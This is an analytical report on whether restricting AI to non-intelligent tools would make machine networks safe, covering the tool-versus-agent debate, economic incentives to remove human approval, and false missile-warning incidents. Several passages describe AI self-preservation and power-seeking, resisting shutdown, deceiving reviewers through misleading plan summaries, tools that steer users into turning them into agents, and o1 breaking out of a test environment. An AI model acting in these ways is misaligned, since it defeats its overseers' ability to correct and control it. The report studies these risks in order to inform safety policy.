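# Whether Keeping AI to Non-Intelligent Tools Would Make Networks of Machines Safe

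## The argument and the words it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do work that takes thought when a person does it, such as planning a journey, translating a letter or writing a program. Writers have worried since at least the 1860s that machines might outgrow the people who make them, and much AI safety research is about how to make very capable machines behave well. A blunter proposal is not to build such machines and to keep to *non-intelligent tools*, which carry out a fixed, specified function and do not learn, plan or adapt beyond it. On this view, such tools cannot threaten humanity, even when a million of them share one network.

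Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Machines can cause a catastrophe only if they are intelligent.
2. A network of machines that are each below the limit is itself below the limit.
3. People can draw the line between intelligent and non-intelligent machines.
4. People can check that machines stay below that line.

Therefore the limit keeps networks of machines safe.

*The limit* is the proposed rule that no machine may be intelligent, whatever definition of "intelligent" the rule's drafters choose. A *network* is any group of machines that exchange data, commands or resources, so that the behaviour of one changes the behaviour of others. Examples are the generators on a power grid and the trading programs on a stock exchange.

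The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Here C(x) means "x can cause a catastrophe", I(x) means "x is intelligent", and N is a network. By premise 1, C(N) implies I(N). By premise 2, if I(m) is false for every machine m in N, then I(N) is false, and so C(N) is false. Premises 3 and 4 concern whether anyone could make I(m) false for every machine. That takes a definition of intelligence clear enough to apply, and a way of applying it to machines whose owners may prefer to hide them. The proposal could therefore fail because the danger might remain even if everyone obeyed the rule, or because nobody could enforce the rule even if it were the right one.

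### The route planner and the car

The argument depends on ambiguous words. Bruiger (2018), in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, lists "intelligence", "agent", "goal" and even "machine" among the ambiguous terms of AI, and complains that people in the field took many such words from human experience without asking whether they fit.

A woman wants to get to the airport. The route planner on her phone scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. She can follow it, ask for another, or ignore it. If she instead gets into a self-driving car and names the same destination, the car finds the same route and drives it.

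The planner is a *tool* and the car is an *agent*. In his 2012 post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky explains the difference with two short sets of instructions. Both start by calculating the action A that would maximise some parameter P, given a set of data D. The tool then presents the result to the user in a readable form, with the likely effects of A and the other actions that score well. The agent instead does A. The two differ in who acts on the answer, not in how good the answer is. Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which he calls "far more intelligent than I am" at planning routes.

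An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without anyone approving each step. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a program asked to arrange a holiday abroad. The program breaks the goal into parts, makes a plan and works through a long series of actions until the holiday is arranged. A program that only listed flights and hotels would be a tool, no matter how good the list was.

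The planner and the car are both *narrow* because each handles only one kind of task. A *general* system handles many kinds. Narrow and general are the ends of a scale, and most software is near the narrow end.

The word *autonomous* causes the most confusion. It ordinarily means acting without outside direction or control, and the car is autonomous in this sense because nobody confirms each turn. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes a different definition from Russell and Norvig's textbook, under which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of on what it perceives and learns for itself. By that definition, a car that followed only its maker's rules would lack autonomy even with nobody inside it. From here on, this report uses the ordinary sense, independence of action, because the dispute over tools is mostly about who decides.

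Autonomy in the ordinary sense also depends on the way people set a system up. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) separates it from a system's *action space*, the set of things the system is able to do in the world, and finds that the software tools connected to a system fix its action space while its configuration fixes its autonomy. Somebody who wires a route planner to a steering wheel has changed what it can do. Somebody who then removes the button marked "confirm" has made it autonomous. Neither change improves its choice of route. (A real self-driving car needs far more than a route, of course, since it has to recognise pedestrians and red lights.)

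### Three properties and three meanings of "only tools"

A rule that keeps AI to tools could separately limit three properties. *Autonomy* is independence of action, *generality* is breadth of tasks, and *intelligence* is competence at tasks. This definition of intelligence is enough for now, though the attempt to draw a line between intelligent and non-intelligent tools depends on existing formal definitions.

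The properties come apart in familiar machines:

| Machine | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light on a fixed timer | High: nobody approves each change | Low | None |
| Route planner | Low: the driver decides | Low | High, at routes |
| Self-driving car | High | Low | High, at driving |
| Assistant that answers questions on any subject | Low: it only answers | High | High |

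An "only tools" rule could limit the property in any one of the three columns, and each version permits different machines. A limit on autonomy allows the planner and the assistant and forbids the car. Read literally, it also forbids the traffic light, which nobody intends, so its supporters need a further test of which independent actions matter. A limit on generality allows the car and forbids the assistant. A limit on intelligence, the strict proposal, forbids the car and the assistant and allows the traffic light. The planner is a hard case for this limit, because someone could call it a fixed procedure that adds up distances and compares the totals, or could say with Karnofsky that it beats him at a task that takes intelligence.

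In discussions of AI risk, "tool" usually refers to a limit on autonomy. LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, defines *tool AI* as AI that people build to use as a tool, rather than an agent with its own goals and actions. A tool AI may be highly intelligent, but it leaves decisions and actions to people. Others would limit generality. A reader commenting on Karl's *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* agrees with him that safe, narrow AI could deliver almost everything people hope for from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across the whole range of mental work.

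An argument against one version of the proposal often doesn't apply to the others. For example, a critic might warn that a brilliant planning program could mislead the people who read its plans. This is a serious problem for a limit on autonomy, which allows such a program, but not for the strict proposal, which forbids it. Another critic might object that a ban on intelligence would deprive the world of new medicines. Defenders of the strict proposal have to answer that objection, whereas someone who only wants to limit generality can reply that a narrow system would still be allowed to search for medicines.

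It is less clear that engineers can limit one property while raising another. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), describe agents along four dimensions. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) lists the four as autonomy, generality, *efficacy* (the ability to act directly on the surroundings) and *goal complexity* (the ability to form and pursue elaborate goals by breaking them into smaller ones). Intelligence is not listed separately, though goal complexity covers a good part of it. The dimensions are distinct, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that a system's position on them can shift. Better reasoning may raise autonomy and goal complexity together, because a system that can get around an obstacle by itself no longer needs a person's help. Bruiger goes further and doubts that a machine could have the breadth and ability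 people want from AGI without also being fully autonomous, and so beyond their control. The route planner shows that this conjecture fails for narrow tasks, but it may well hold for broad ones.

### From Butler to Karnofsky

Samuel Butler proposed an early and far more sweeping version in a letter printed in the *Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863 under the name Cellarius. The letter appears in *Canterbury Pieces*, a collection of his newspaper writing from New Zealand. Butler applied Charles Darwin's *Origin of Species*, then less than four years old, to machinery. He argued that people select machines for their usefulness as nature selects among animals, and that machines develop much faster. People, he wrote, were daily giving machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would serve them as intellect had served mankind. He predicted that man would in time be to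 the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. His remedy was to destroy every machine of every sort, and he took any objection that this was impossible as proof that the servitude had already begun.

In July 1865 the same paper printed a piece in which Butler took the other side. He called the earlier correspondent's view a mistake and described machines as extra limbs of the human body, so that a train is a very large foot that five hundred people may own at once. Much of the later quarrel already appears in this disagreement over whether machines are rivals, as in the 1863 letter, or tools, as in the 1865 piece.

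Butler developed the material into his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, about a country that has destroyed its machines. The destruction was prompted by a treatise whose fictional author writes, "I fear none of the existing machines". He fears how fast they are changing, and he recommends destroying the more advanced ones, though he admits they are harmless in themselves. He also comes close to discussing networks. When one locomotive whistles and another backs away, he observes, the signal still has to pass through a driver's ears, but he imagines a day when the machines will do the hearing themselves.

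The treatise asks of consciousness, "Who can draw the line?", and the Erewhonians face a practical version of the question when they decide which machines to destroy. They choose a cutoff date, condemning every invention of the previous 271 years. They reach that figure after years of arguing over whether to spare a kind of mangle popular with washerwomen, which falls just inside the ban. A date is easy to state and fairly easy to check, but it has little to do with how dangerous a machine is. Enforcement also goes badly, and the civil wars over the machines are said to have killed half the population.

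Butler was not proposing a plan for government. In *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, a letter to Darwin, he explained that he meant the chapter on machines to show how a little ingenuity and distortion can defend an absurd proposition. The comparison with the modern proposal is still useful. Butler's Cellarius wanted no machines, so he needed no definition of intelligence and no inspectors to measure it. The modern limit would spare looms, clocks and traffic lights, which makes it much easier to accept, but its supporters must say where intelligence starts.

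Karnofsky drew the line in a different place again. In 2012 he was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and he explained why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the idea of a "tool mode" to a 2011 exchange between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute. Karnofsky thought the institute had neglected a safer option, a highly intelligent AI that people run only as a tool. Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools versus agents*, soon doubted that it would be much safer. Both Karnofsky and Armstrong assumed that the tool might be cleverer than its users. The best-known case for tools therefore differs from the strict proposal, which allows only non-intelligent tools, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

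### What "dangerous" means

People who say that a machine is or is not dangerous may have very different amounts of harm in mind. Three levels need separating.

A *local accident* harms the people near it. For example, a route planner with an old map might send a driver onto a flooded road. A *large-scale disaster* kills or ruins thousands or millions of people, but the rest of humanity carries on. This could happen if every ambulance service in a country used the same planner and it failed during an earthquake. At the gravest level, a *threat to humanity's survival or control*, people either die out or permanently lose the power to decide their own future.

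Humanity could survive and still lose control to machines, as Butler's letter of 1863 describes. Butler expected people to live on under the machines, and probably to live better than before, since the machines would still need people to feed and repair them.

"Catastrophe" in premise 1 covers the two higher levels. It leaves out local accidents because everyone accepts that an unintelligent machine can cause one. Whether such a machine can cause a disaster is disputed. A supporter of the limit who loses that dispute can still claim that only a threat to survival or control requires intelligence. This narrower claim is harder to refute, but it is a weaker reason for the limit, because it supports the limit only as a way to prevent extinction, not a disaster that kills ten million people.

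Even the narrower claim is open to question. The letter of 1863 describes people losing control through dependence, as more and more of them spend their lives tending machines they can no longer do without. This requires no machine to outwit anyone. It is doubtful that such dependence amounts to losing control, since a country that would starve without its power grid can still decide how to run the grid. But because it might, premise 1 needs an argument at every level above the local accident.

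The next section covers the more common proposal, a limit on autonomy, and the pressures that turn tools into agents. The report then tests premise 1, that catastrophe requires intelligence, against single machines that cause mass harm without any intelligence and against failures that spread through networks. It tests premise 2 in the sections on how limited machines combine into a capable whole and how separate programs come to act together. Premise 3 depends on whether any definition or measurement can mark where intelligence begins, and premise 4 depends on what inspectors could detect.

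## The case for tools, and the pressure to turn them into agents

The case for tools starts from a theory about why a capable machine might act against people. Suppose an agent picks whichever action makes some goal most likely. For nearly every goal, the agent is more likely to succeed if it keeps running than if somebody switches it off, so an action that prevents the shutdown scores higher than one that permits it. The same comparison favours acquiring money and computing power, which help with nearly any goal, and deceiving whoever might interfere. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites a long line of theoretical work for the conclusion that self-preservation and power-seeking follow from a capable system's pursuit of almost any goal.

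If a route planner has no goal of its own, its scores don't depend on whether the driver will switch off her phone tonight, so no route scores higher for stopping her. Karnofsky made much the same point about Google Maps in 2012, saying that it may misread a question and rank the wrong answer first, but that nobody has reason to expect deliberate trickery. The argument allows that tools make mistakes, even serious ones, but holds that these mistakes don't all push in one direction, as the actions of a machine with a bad goal would. It covers only deliberate harm, so even an accident that killed a million people would not refute it.

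### What each version restricts

Karnofsky's version restricts what an AI can do without human approval. He thought it practical because in most software a programmer can separate the step that computes the best action from the step that carries it out. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes his example of Watson, IBM's question-answering program. Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but its operators could as easily have had it list its top candidate answers with a score beside each.

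Karnofsky also distinguished his tool from an *oracle* in a box, an AI with aims of its own whose makers confine it and accept only answers from it. His tool would not need confining because it would have no aims of its own. He expected a general-purpose tool to help researchers work out how to make agents safe, perhaps so much that their earlier work on the problem would no longer matter.

In his essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre would forbid systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable all at once, and he calls the rest "Tool AI". *Engineering the future*, the essay's ninth chapter, describes an auction-bidding bot as only autonomous, a small language model as only general, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, as capable but narrow. Aguirre would allow systems with two of the properties, under close management. He compares a tool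 to a chainsaw, which can still cause serious injury, and the forbidden kind of system to a pet tiger.

Aguirre says people must make the important decisions themselves, rather than just press "confirm". Where a system does act alone, he says its makers must guarantee limits on what it can do. By a guarantee he means a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as other safety-critical fields already demand. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the program down. Engineers can prove such things today only for quite short programs and simple properties, and Aguirre calls the larger plan very ambitious.

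Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little under his rule. Nuclear physics and medicine already have human researchers, and good tools would speed up their work. He admits that some cures would come later and calls this a real loss. He still favours waiting, because people can build AGI later, once they know how to do it safely, but may not get a second try if they rush. That argument is weaker for a country that can't make its rivals wait too. Aguirre also acknowledges that his tools would leave serious problems in place, including easy access to expertise for someone who wants a chemical weapon, mass impersonation, lost jobs and personalised manipulation. His answer to whether people can manage all this is "a clear…maybe".

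Bengio and his colleagues propose restricting an AI system's goals because they worry that it can acquire goals nobody gave it. A language model learns by imitating human writing, which is full of people who want things. Later training rewards the model's answers for their effect on the people who grade them. As a remedy, they propose a *disinterested* predictor, which estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no preference about what happens next.

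Two features of the design are meant to keep goals out. One is how it treats text. Suppose a builder's brochure says that a bridge is safe. An ordinary language model learns to produce such sentences. The predictor would instead receive the fact that the brochure said so, and would treat the bridge's safety as a hidden fact to infer from this and other evidence. It is trained to explain boasts, lies and pleas for survival, and isn't rewarded for copying them. The target is P_n(·) = P_0(· | D_n), where P_0 is a set of prior probabilities and D_n is a fixed collection of n observations. The trained predictor, Q, approximates P_n.

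The other feature is that training is *consequence-invariant*, which means no step may favour one version of Q over another because of what happened after people used its predictions. Developers would break this rule if they kept whichever version of a chatbot pleased its users most.

From these conditions Bengio and colleagues derive a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

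chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of predictors with similar training error, and C is the factor by which training can raise that share. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were one thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that R should be tiny because a predictor that hid a harmful plan from safety checks would have to give many false answers that were consistent with each other, and very few predictors would do that by chance. C is the weak part of the argument, because they prove the inequality but only argue that C is small, on the ground that nothing in the training signal favours dangerous predictors.

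The bound does not cover honest mistakes, misuse, or any agent that people build around the predictor. It also covers only one predictor at a time, and whether the safety survives when several interact is left to future work. That is a large gap if the proposal is to connect a million machines.

| Rule | What it forbids | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tool mode | Acting without a person's approval | A planner much cleverer than its users |
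| Aguirre's triple intersection | High autonomy, generality and capability together | Any two of them, under close management |
| The disinterested predictor | Goals, and training that rewards outcomes | Better forecasts than any expert's |
| The limit | Intelligence | Fixed, specified functions |

Only the rule in the last row forbids intelligence. The other rules are largely meant to preserve it, because the benefits their supporters promise come from machines that are better than people at something.

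The strict version would be simpler. Nobody would have to find out whether an intelligent system had picked up a goal during training, because there would be no intelligent systems. Machines also couldn't supply the chemical expertise that Aguirre worries about. But people would lose AlphaGo, speech recognition, most computer searches for new medicines, and the disinterested predictor. They would also lose help with safety. Aguirre wants AI to write proofs that ordinary software is secure, but an AI that could do this would be intelligent enough to be banned.

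### When a person reads the plan first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* and renamed the proposal "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". He argued that tools and agents share the part that is hard to make safe. Both compute which action would maximise some parameter P. If P leaves out something people care about, the highest-scoring action may be horrible, and it is the same action whether the program prints it or performs it.

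An example in *Tools versus agents* shows why Karnofsky thought it was a big improvement for an AI to print its plan instead of carrying it out. Somebody asks an AI to prevent human suffering, and it finds two plans: kill all humans, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent might carry out either plan, but a tool would leave the choice to the person reading them, who has the values that the program lacks.

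This works when the bad plan looks bad. But a plan for a goal as large as ending disease could run to thousands of steps, and the reader would see a summary. The summary might omit a drawback because nobody specified that it mattered, or it might make the plan look as attractive as possible. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* credits this point to Armstrong and adds that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it.

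A forecast can also cause what it predicts. If a program predicts that a bank will fail and its users publish the prediction, customers may rush to withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. A program that searched for the most accurate prediction, and accounted for the effects of making it, could end up favouring predictions that make themselves true, without any intent to cause harm.

Defenders of tools reply that somebody would have to build the program that way. A planner can choose its answer in one step and present it to the reader in another, and neither step has to score the reader's reaction. In Bengio and colleagues' more detailed version of this reply, the predictor may estimate what would follow from publishing a forecast, but training never rewards it for what actually follows. If several forecasts would each come true once published, separate code that people can inspect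 chooses among them.

Yudkowsky objected that calling a system a tool doesn't guarantee any of this. He pointed to AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent, which in Yudkowsky's view would kill its designer. He thought a tool built to Hutter's design would do so too, because connecting the same mathematics to a screen doesn't change what it computes. He allowed that tools might be somewhat safer than agents, so the dispute is over how much safer, and whether the dangerous designs are a small share of possible tools or most of the powerful ones.

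The objection matters more when users can't check what the tool gives them. A driver can see that a route leads into a lake, and a chemist can test a proposed drug on cells before anyone takes it, but nobody can test a thirty-year economic plan this way. Approval protects people only while they understand what they are approving, so it protects them least with the very capable general tools that Karnofsky had the highest hopes for.

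### Why users might convert their tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent researcher Gwern argues that even if a tool were safe, its users would profit by turning it into an agent.

The economic part of his argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when one part of it gets faster. If that part takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

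1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. However large s grows, the result never exceeds 1/(1 − f). If a human overseer causes half the delay in a trading program's decisions, then f is 0.5 for the program's half, and no improvement to the program can more than double the overall speed.

Suppose an insurer's program needs 60 minutes to assess a claim, and a clerk then needs 5 minutes to approve the result. Removing the clerk would save about 8 per cent of the time, which is hardly worth the risk. If the program improves and needs only 1 minute, removing the clerk would cut the process from 6 minutes to 1. The clerk works as fast as before, but because the program is faster, her approval now takes up most of the total time, and the insurer has a much stronger reason to remove her.

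The person may also stop adding anything. In *advanced chess*, where human players consult chess programs during the game, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. As the programs improved, according to Gwern, players around 2007 increasingly won because their human opponents made errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People who mostly approve a machine's choices also lose the skill to judge them, just as drivers who always follow the satnav lose the skill to judge its directions. And customers usually want a result, such as getting to the airport, rather than advice on how to achieve it. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the shift from tools to agents, but he expects the pressure to remain.

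He also claims that agents will be more intelligent than tools, and he considers this the more important part of his argument. The short proof is that an agent can do everything a tool does by not acting. If T is the set of things a tool can do and A is the larger set open to an agent, then the best result in A is at least as good as the best result in T. The agent must have learned when acting doesn't help, which takes data. The proof doesn't establish that agents are safe, since the larger set also contains more ways to do harm.

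The longer version describes choices a program can make to improve learning, such as which part of an image to examine closely, how long to work on a hard question, which examples to study, or which experiment to run next. Suppose an engineer wants to find the temperature at which a material cracks, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing random temperatures would take on the order of a thousand attempts. If she chooses each test to halve the remaining range, she needs about ten. At least on simple problems, choosing the examples can reduce the number needed to reach an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

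Some tasks are hopeless without this freedom. A record of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a program that only studied the record would have nothing to learn from. AlphaGo began by predicting the moves in human games, which brought it to professional strength, and it became superhuman only after playing against itself. Gwern concedes that systems with this freedom are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train.

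This part of the argument proves less than it seems to. Most of the choices on the list happen during training or inside a calculation, and choosing which photograph to study next doesn't steer the world. A company could let a program pick its own training examples and still sell a product that only answers questions. AlphaGo played against itself countless times, and at the end of it could only play Go. Gwern would answer that there is no sharp boundary between a program and its surroundings. Route planners only give advice, for instance, but so many drivers follow the advice that it changes the traffic. That is a fair warning about tools, though it doesn't show that they have to become agents. (Eric Drexler, a researcher who pictures AI as a collection of services, expects narrow tools to win economically anyway.)

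The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied directly to Gwern that tools and agents will specialise. He argues that the most efficient way to turn calculation into intelligence is to train a very large model to predict static data, such as text that people have already written. He describes GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, as an "intelligence forklift" with a light adapter on top. The forklift is the predictor, which took 99.9 per cent of the calculation, and the adapter turns it into a useful chatbot. Barak expects people to build agents and find them useful, but he thinks a part with no goals can still supply most of the intelligence. He doesn't claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits.

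His figure describes a model from 2022, and developers have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results. Even if the figure is right, it is a problem for a rule that permits tools and forbids agents. If the predictor accounts for 99.9 per cent of the calculation, anyone who already has one can add the rest with about a thousandth of the computation. *llms as a planning overhang*, a forum post, raises a similar worry that planning tools give later agents a head start. It concludes that it may be better to speed up research on agents and slow down work on planners, the reverse of what Karnofsky and Aguirre recommend.

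The pressure so far has come from people, but Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* suggests that it could also come from the tool's own advice. Someone might ask a planning tool for the best way to reach a goal with the money, energy and influence available. The tool is itself one of the available resources, and it is clever and may be uniquely good at the job, so for almost any goal the best plan may be to run the tool as an agent with that goal. This may not be obvious from the plan, which could be a complicated scheme that has this as a side effect, or could lead people to consult the tool constantly and always do what it recommends.

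Readers of the post objected that hammers, digital watches and compilers have never turned into agents. One argued that telling a tool to do a finite task and stop would prevent this, because a tool that spawned a tireless agent would violate the instruction to stop. Armstrong answered that a tool can suggest a plan and stop as instructed, and the plan can still be to turn the tool into an agent. He seems right, but his argument assumes a tool that can represent itself as a resource, searches very widely among plans, and faces no penalty for plans that remove people from the process. He called it a toy example and left open how far it applies to real systems.

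### What the difference might be worth

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has tried to put a number on the economic side of the choice. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where AI can replace them. The models for total output Y are

Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1−α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (H + ωN))^(1−α)

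where K is physical capital, A the level of technology, H the number of human workers and N the number of AI agents. The exponent α is 0.35, a standard value for capital's share of output. One agent does the work of ω people, with ω between 1 and 10.

The important difference is that H grows only as fast as the population, while N grows with the stock of computing hardware, so a company in Agent World can buy more workers. The same holds for research, which raises A. AI tools make each human researcher 10 to 90 per cent more productive, whereas agents join the research staff, each worth between 1 and 20 people. New ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so steady progress takes more and more researchers, which only Agent World can readily supply.

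Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain values at random each time.

| Scenario | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean size of economy in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, the Agent World economy ends up 3.55 times as large as the Tool World economy. A small number of runs with explosive growth account for much of that average. If both economies grew at their median rates for twenty years, Agent World would end up about 1.65 times as large. Tool World ends up larger in roughly 2 per cent of the runs, because the agents in those runs are inefficient and have little hardware to run on.

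Sytsma acknowledges that the assumptions determine the direction of the result, because Tool World depends by definition on the size of the human population. Sytsma also assumes that in Agent World every safety problem is solved, there is no social disruption, and agents substitute perfectly for workers. Studies that Sytsma cites suggest that current AI complements people more than it replaces them, which would narrow the gap between the two worlds. The worlds also differ in two ways at once, since Tool World has narrow systems that assist people while Agent World has general systems that act on their own. The model therefore can't show how much of the gain comes from autonomy and how much from generality. Aguirre would also permit some systems that fit neither world.

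The figures are more useful as a measure of the temptation to build agents. By these estimates, Tool World would need benefits outside the model, such as safety, worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's output to make up for what it loses by 2045. Sytsma calls this threshold relatively modest, given that the alternative may be extinction. But in the model's median case, letting agents begin to multiply one year sooner is worth about 60 per cent of a year's output. Much of that gain could go to whoever moved first, while the whole world would share the benefit of caution.

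In the model, economies where agents make up less than a quarter of researchers grow only slightly faster than Tool World, and spectacular growth appears where agents make up at least 90 per cent. If this is right, a country that cautiously allowed a few agents would gain little and have a strong reason to allow many more.

The table also bears on the strict proposal, though Sytsma didn't set out to test it. Tool World is only 3 per cent richer in 2045 than a world without AI. In this model, most of the lost output comes from giving up agents, and giving up the tools as well adds little. The real loss would be higher, because the strict proposal would also ban intelligent software that people already rely on, and total output leaves out the value of a cure to the person who needs it.

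### Whether the pressure has appeared

The demand for agents is no longer in doubt. OpenAI opened its language model GPT-3 to outside programmers in June 2020, and within weeks somebody had connected it to a command line to try to make it act on its own. But the next few years supported Karnofsky's picture more than his critics might have expected. Chatbots became useful for a very wide range of tasks while doing little except answer, so generality evidently didn't require much autonomy.

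Developers then began to build agents on purpose. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that users want agents and that selling them makes business sense. It adds that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven, and cites OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of a test environment to fix tests that didn't work. One episode can't establish a tendency. In 2026, however, Bengio and colleagues cited a growing number of studies that report deception and self-preservation in AI systems, including resistance to shutdown.

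By 2026 researchers were studying how people use agents, in work such as *How are AI agents used?*, and no longer only whether anyone would build them. Even Bengio and colleagues, who set out to build a disinterested predictor without goals, want it to work partly inside systems that have goals. It would serve as a *guardrail*, which estimates the harm that an agent's next action might do and blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

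All this supports the economic part of Gwern's argument, but it does not show that agents will replace tools. Sytsma described the economy of 2025 as a mixture of the two, with adoption varying a good deal between industries, and Barak's idea of specialisation predicts that such a mixture will last. We can't tell whether Barak or Gwern is right by counting the agents in use, because many of them may be doing work that no tool did before. It would be better evidence if firms removed human approval from jobs where they used to insist on it, as happened in chess.

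### A tool with no intelligence at all

Armstrong's objection doesn't apply to the strict proposal. A thermostat or a traffic light on a timer doesn't search among plans, so it can't find the plan of becoming an agent. There is also no planning overhang, because there are no planners. Most of Yudkowsky's objection doesn't apply either. An engineer can still specify a fixed function badly, but the machine won't look for a surprising way to satisfy the bad specification, and if the machine is simple enough, she can read through everything it will ever do.

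Gwern argues that agents are more intelligent than tools. If AI is limited to non-intelligent tools, there are no intelligent tools for agents to beat, and the limit also forbids the learning that would improve either. Gwern's claim then becomes an objection to how much the limit gives up. But the more people have to give up, the more reason they have to cheat. A company that secretly ran one good planner while its competitors had only timers and lookup tables would gain more than a company that secretly ran an agent in Tool World.

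The economic argument for turning tools into agents applies almost as strongly when the tools aren't intelligent, because Amdahl's law holds however simple the fast part of a process is. An insurer whose claims program is a fixed table of rules saves just as much time by dismissing the clerk as one with an intelligent program. High-frequency trading already works this way in part. Some of its programs follow quite simple instructions, don't adapt in any general sense, and trade far too quickly for anyone to approve each order. Keeping AI to non-intelligent tools would still allow such programs, and would not remove the incentive to let them run alone.

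## How a machine without intelligence can cause mass harm

An insurer that processes claims with a fixed table of rules and no human review will pay some it should have refused. Premise 1 implies that a program this simple could never cause a catastrophe. Alan Bundy, a computer scientist at Edinburgh, comes close to arguing the opposite in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017). He thinks any threat from AI comes from machines that are too dumb. Their skills are very narrow. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion but couldn't move the pieces on the board. But people who see such a feat tend to assume the machine is clever in other ways too, and trust it with work it can't do.

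Bundy says that dumb machines threaten individual people and not humanity, which on its own would support premise 1. But he adds that they could threaten humanity if people were stupid enough to let one unleash weapons of mass destruction by itself. His "dumb" machines include AlphaGo, which the limit would ban, so his argument isn't quite about non-intelligent tools. The exception still applies to such tools, because even a device as simple as a smoke alarm can trigger something destructive.

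### Authority over something dangerous

A smoke alarm closes a circuit when the particles in the air pass a fixed threshold. If someone burns toast, the alarm sounds and someone opens a window. If an electrician has wired the same circuit to a sprinkler, burning toast floods the kitchen, because the detector turns on the water before anyone can check for a fire.

A false reading causes harm in this way when

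t_act < t_check

where t_act is the time from the reading to the action, and t_check is the time people need to find out that the reading is false and stop the action. Intelligence doesn't appear in the condition. The amount of harm depends on what the machine controls.

Missile-warning systems often give false readings. American satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, but other things on the ground and in the atmosphere give off similar heat. Engineers could make the satellites less sensitive, but the satellites might then miss a real launch. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), US senators Hart and Goldwater count 3,703 routine conferences among duty officers in the eighteen months to June 1980, and 147 more about possible threats to North America. Four cases went on to a more senior threat assessment conference. They involved a rocket body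 falling out of orbit, simulated data, a Soviet training launch and a faulty chip.

None of the four was an attack. A machine that retaliated whenever readings reached that level would have launched four nuclear strikes in eight months.

### The moon, the test data and the chip

The radar station at Thule, in Greenland, had been in service for five days on 5 October 1960 when its signals bounced off the rising moon and the system classed the echoes as a possible missile attack. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) describes the warning as one of a massive Soviet attack, with a certainty of 99.9 per cent. However, *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a declassified official history by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, records that the system predicted no impact points. It also records that NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command,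 and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, treated the alarm as false.

According to the Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the Air Force required the designers in 1957 to screen out meteors and atmospheric phenomena to avoid false alarms. The moon fell into neither category, and engineers added a filter for it later.

On 9 November 1979, data from software that simulated a Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display, and the same picture appeared at SAC and in the Pentagon. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Officers then checked the radars and satellites, which showed no attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that leaders took six minutes to decide against retaliation, and that a technician had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M.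 Phone Call* (2012) calls the story of the wrong tape a distortion. Nobody could explain how the test data reached the display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff couldn't reproduce the failure.

The archive also includes a story from the memoirs of Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a phone call at three in the morning saying that 2,200 missiles were on their way. He was convinced that the United States had to hit back. One minute before he meant to call the president, he learned in another call that other warning systems showed no launches. A person had caught the error before the question of retaliation reached Carter. Kimball (2019) dates the incident to June 1980 instead of November 1979.

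The false alarms of 1980 came from a sensible precaution NORAD took to check that its lines to the other command posts were working. A small computer constantly sent messages along the lines in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. Then a 46-cent chip began to fail and replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, so the messages reported missiles that didn't exist.

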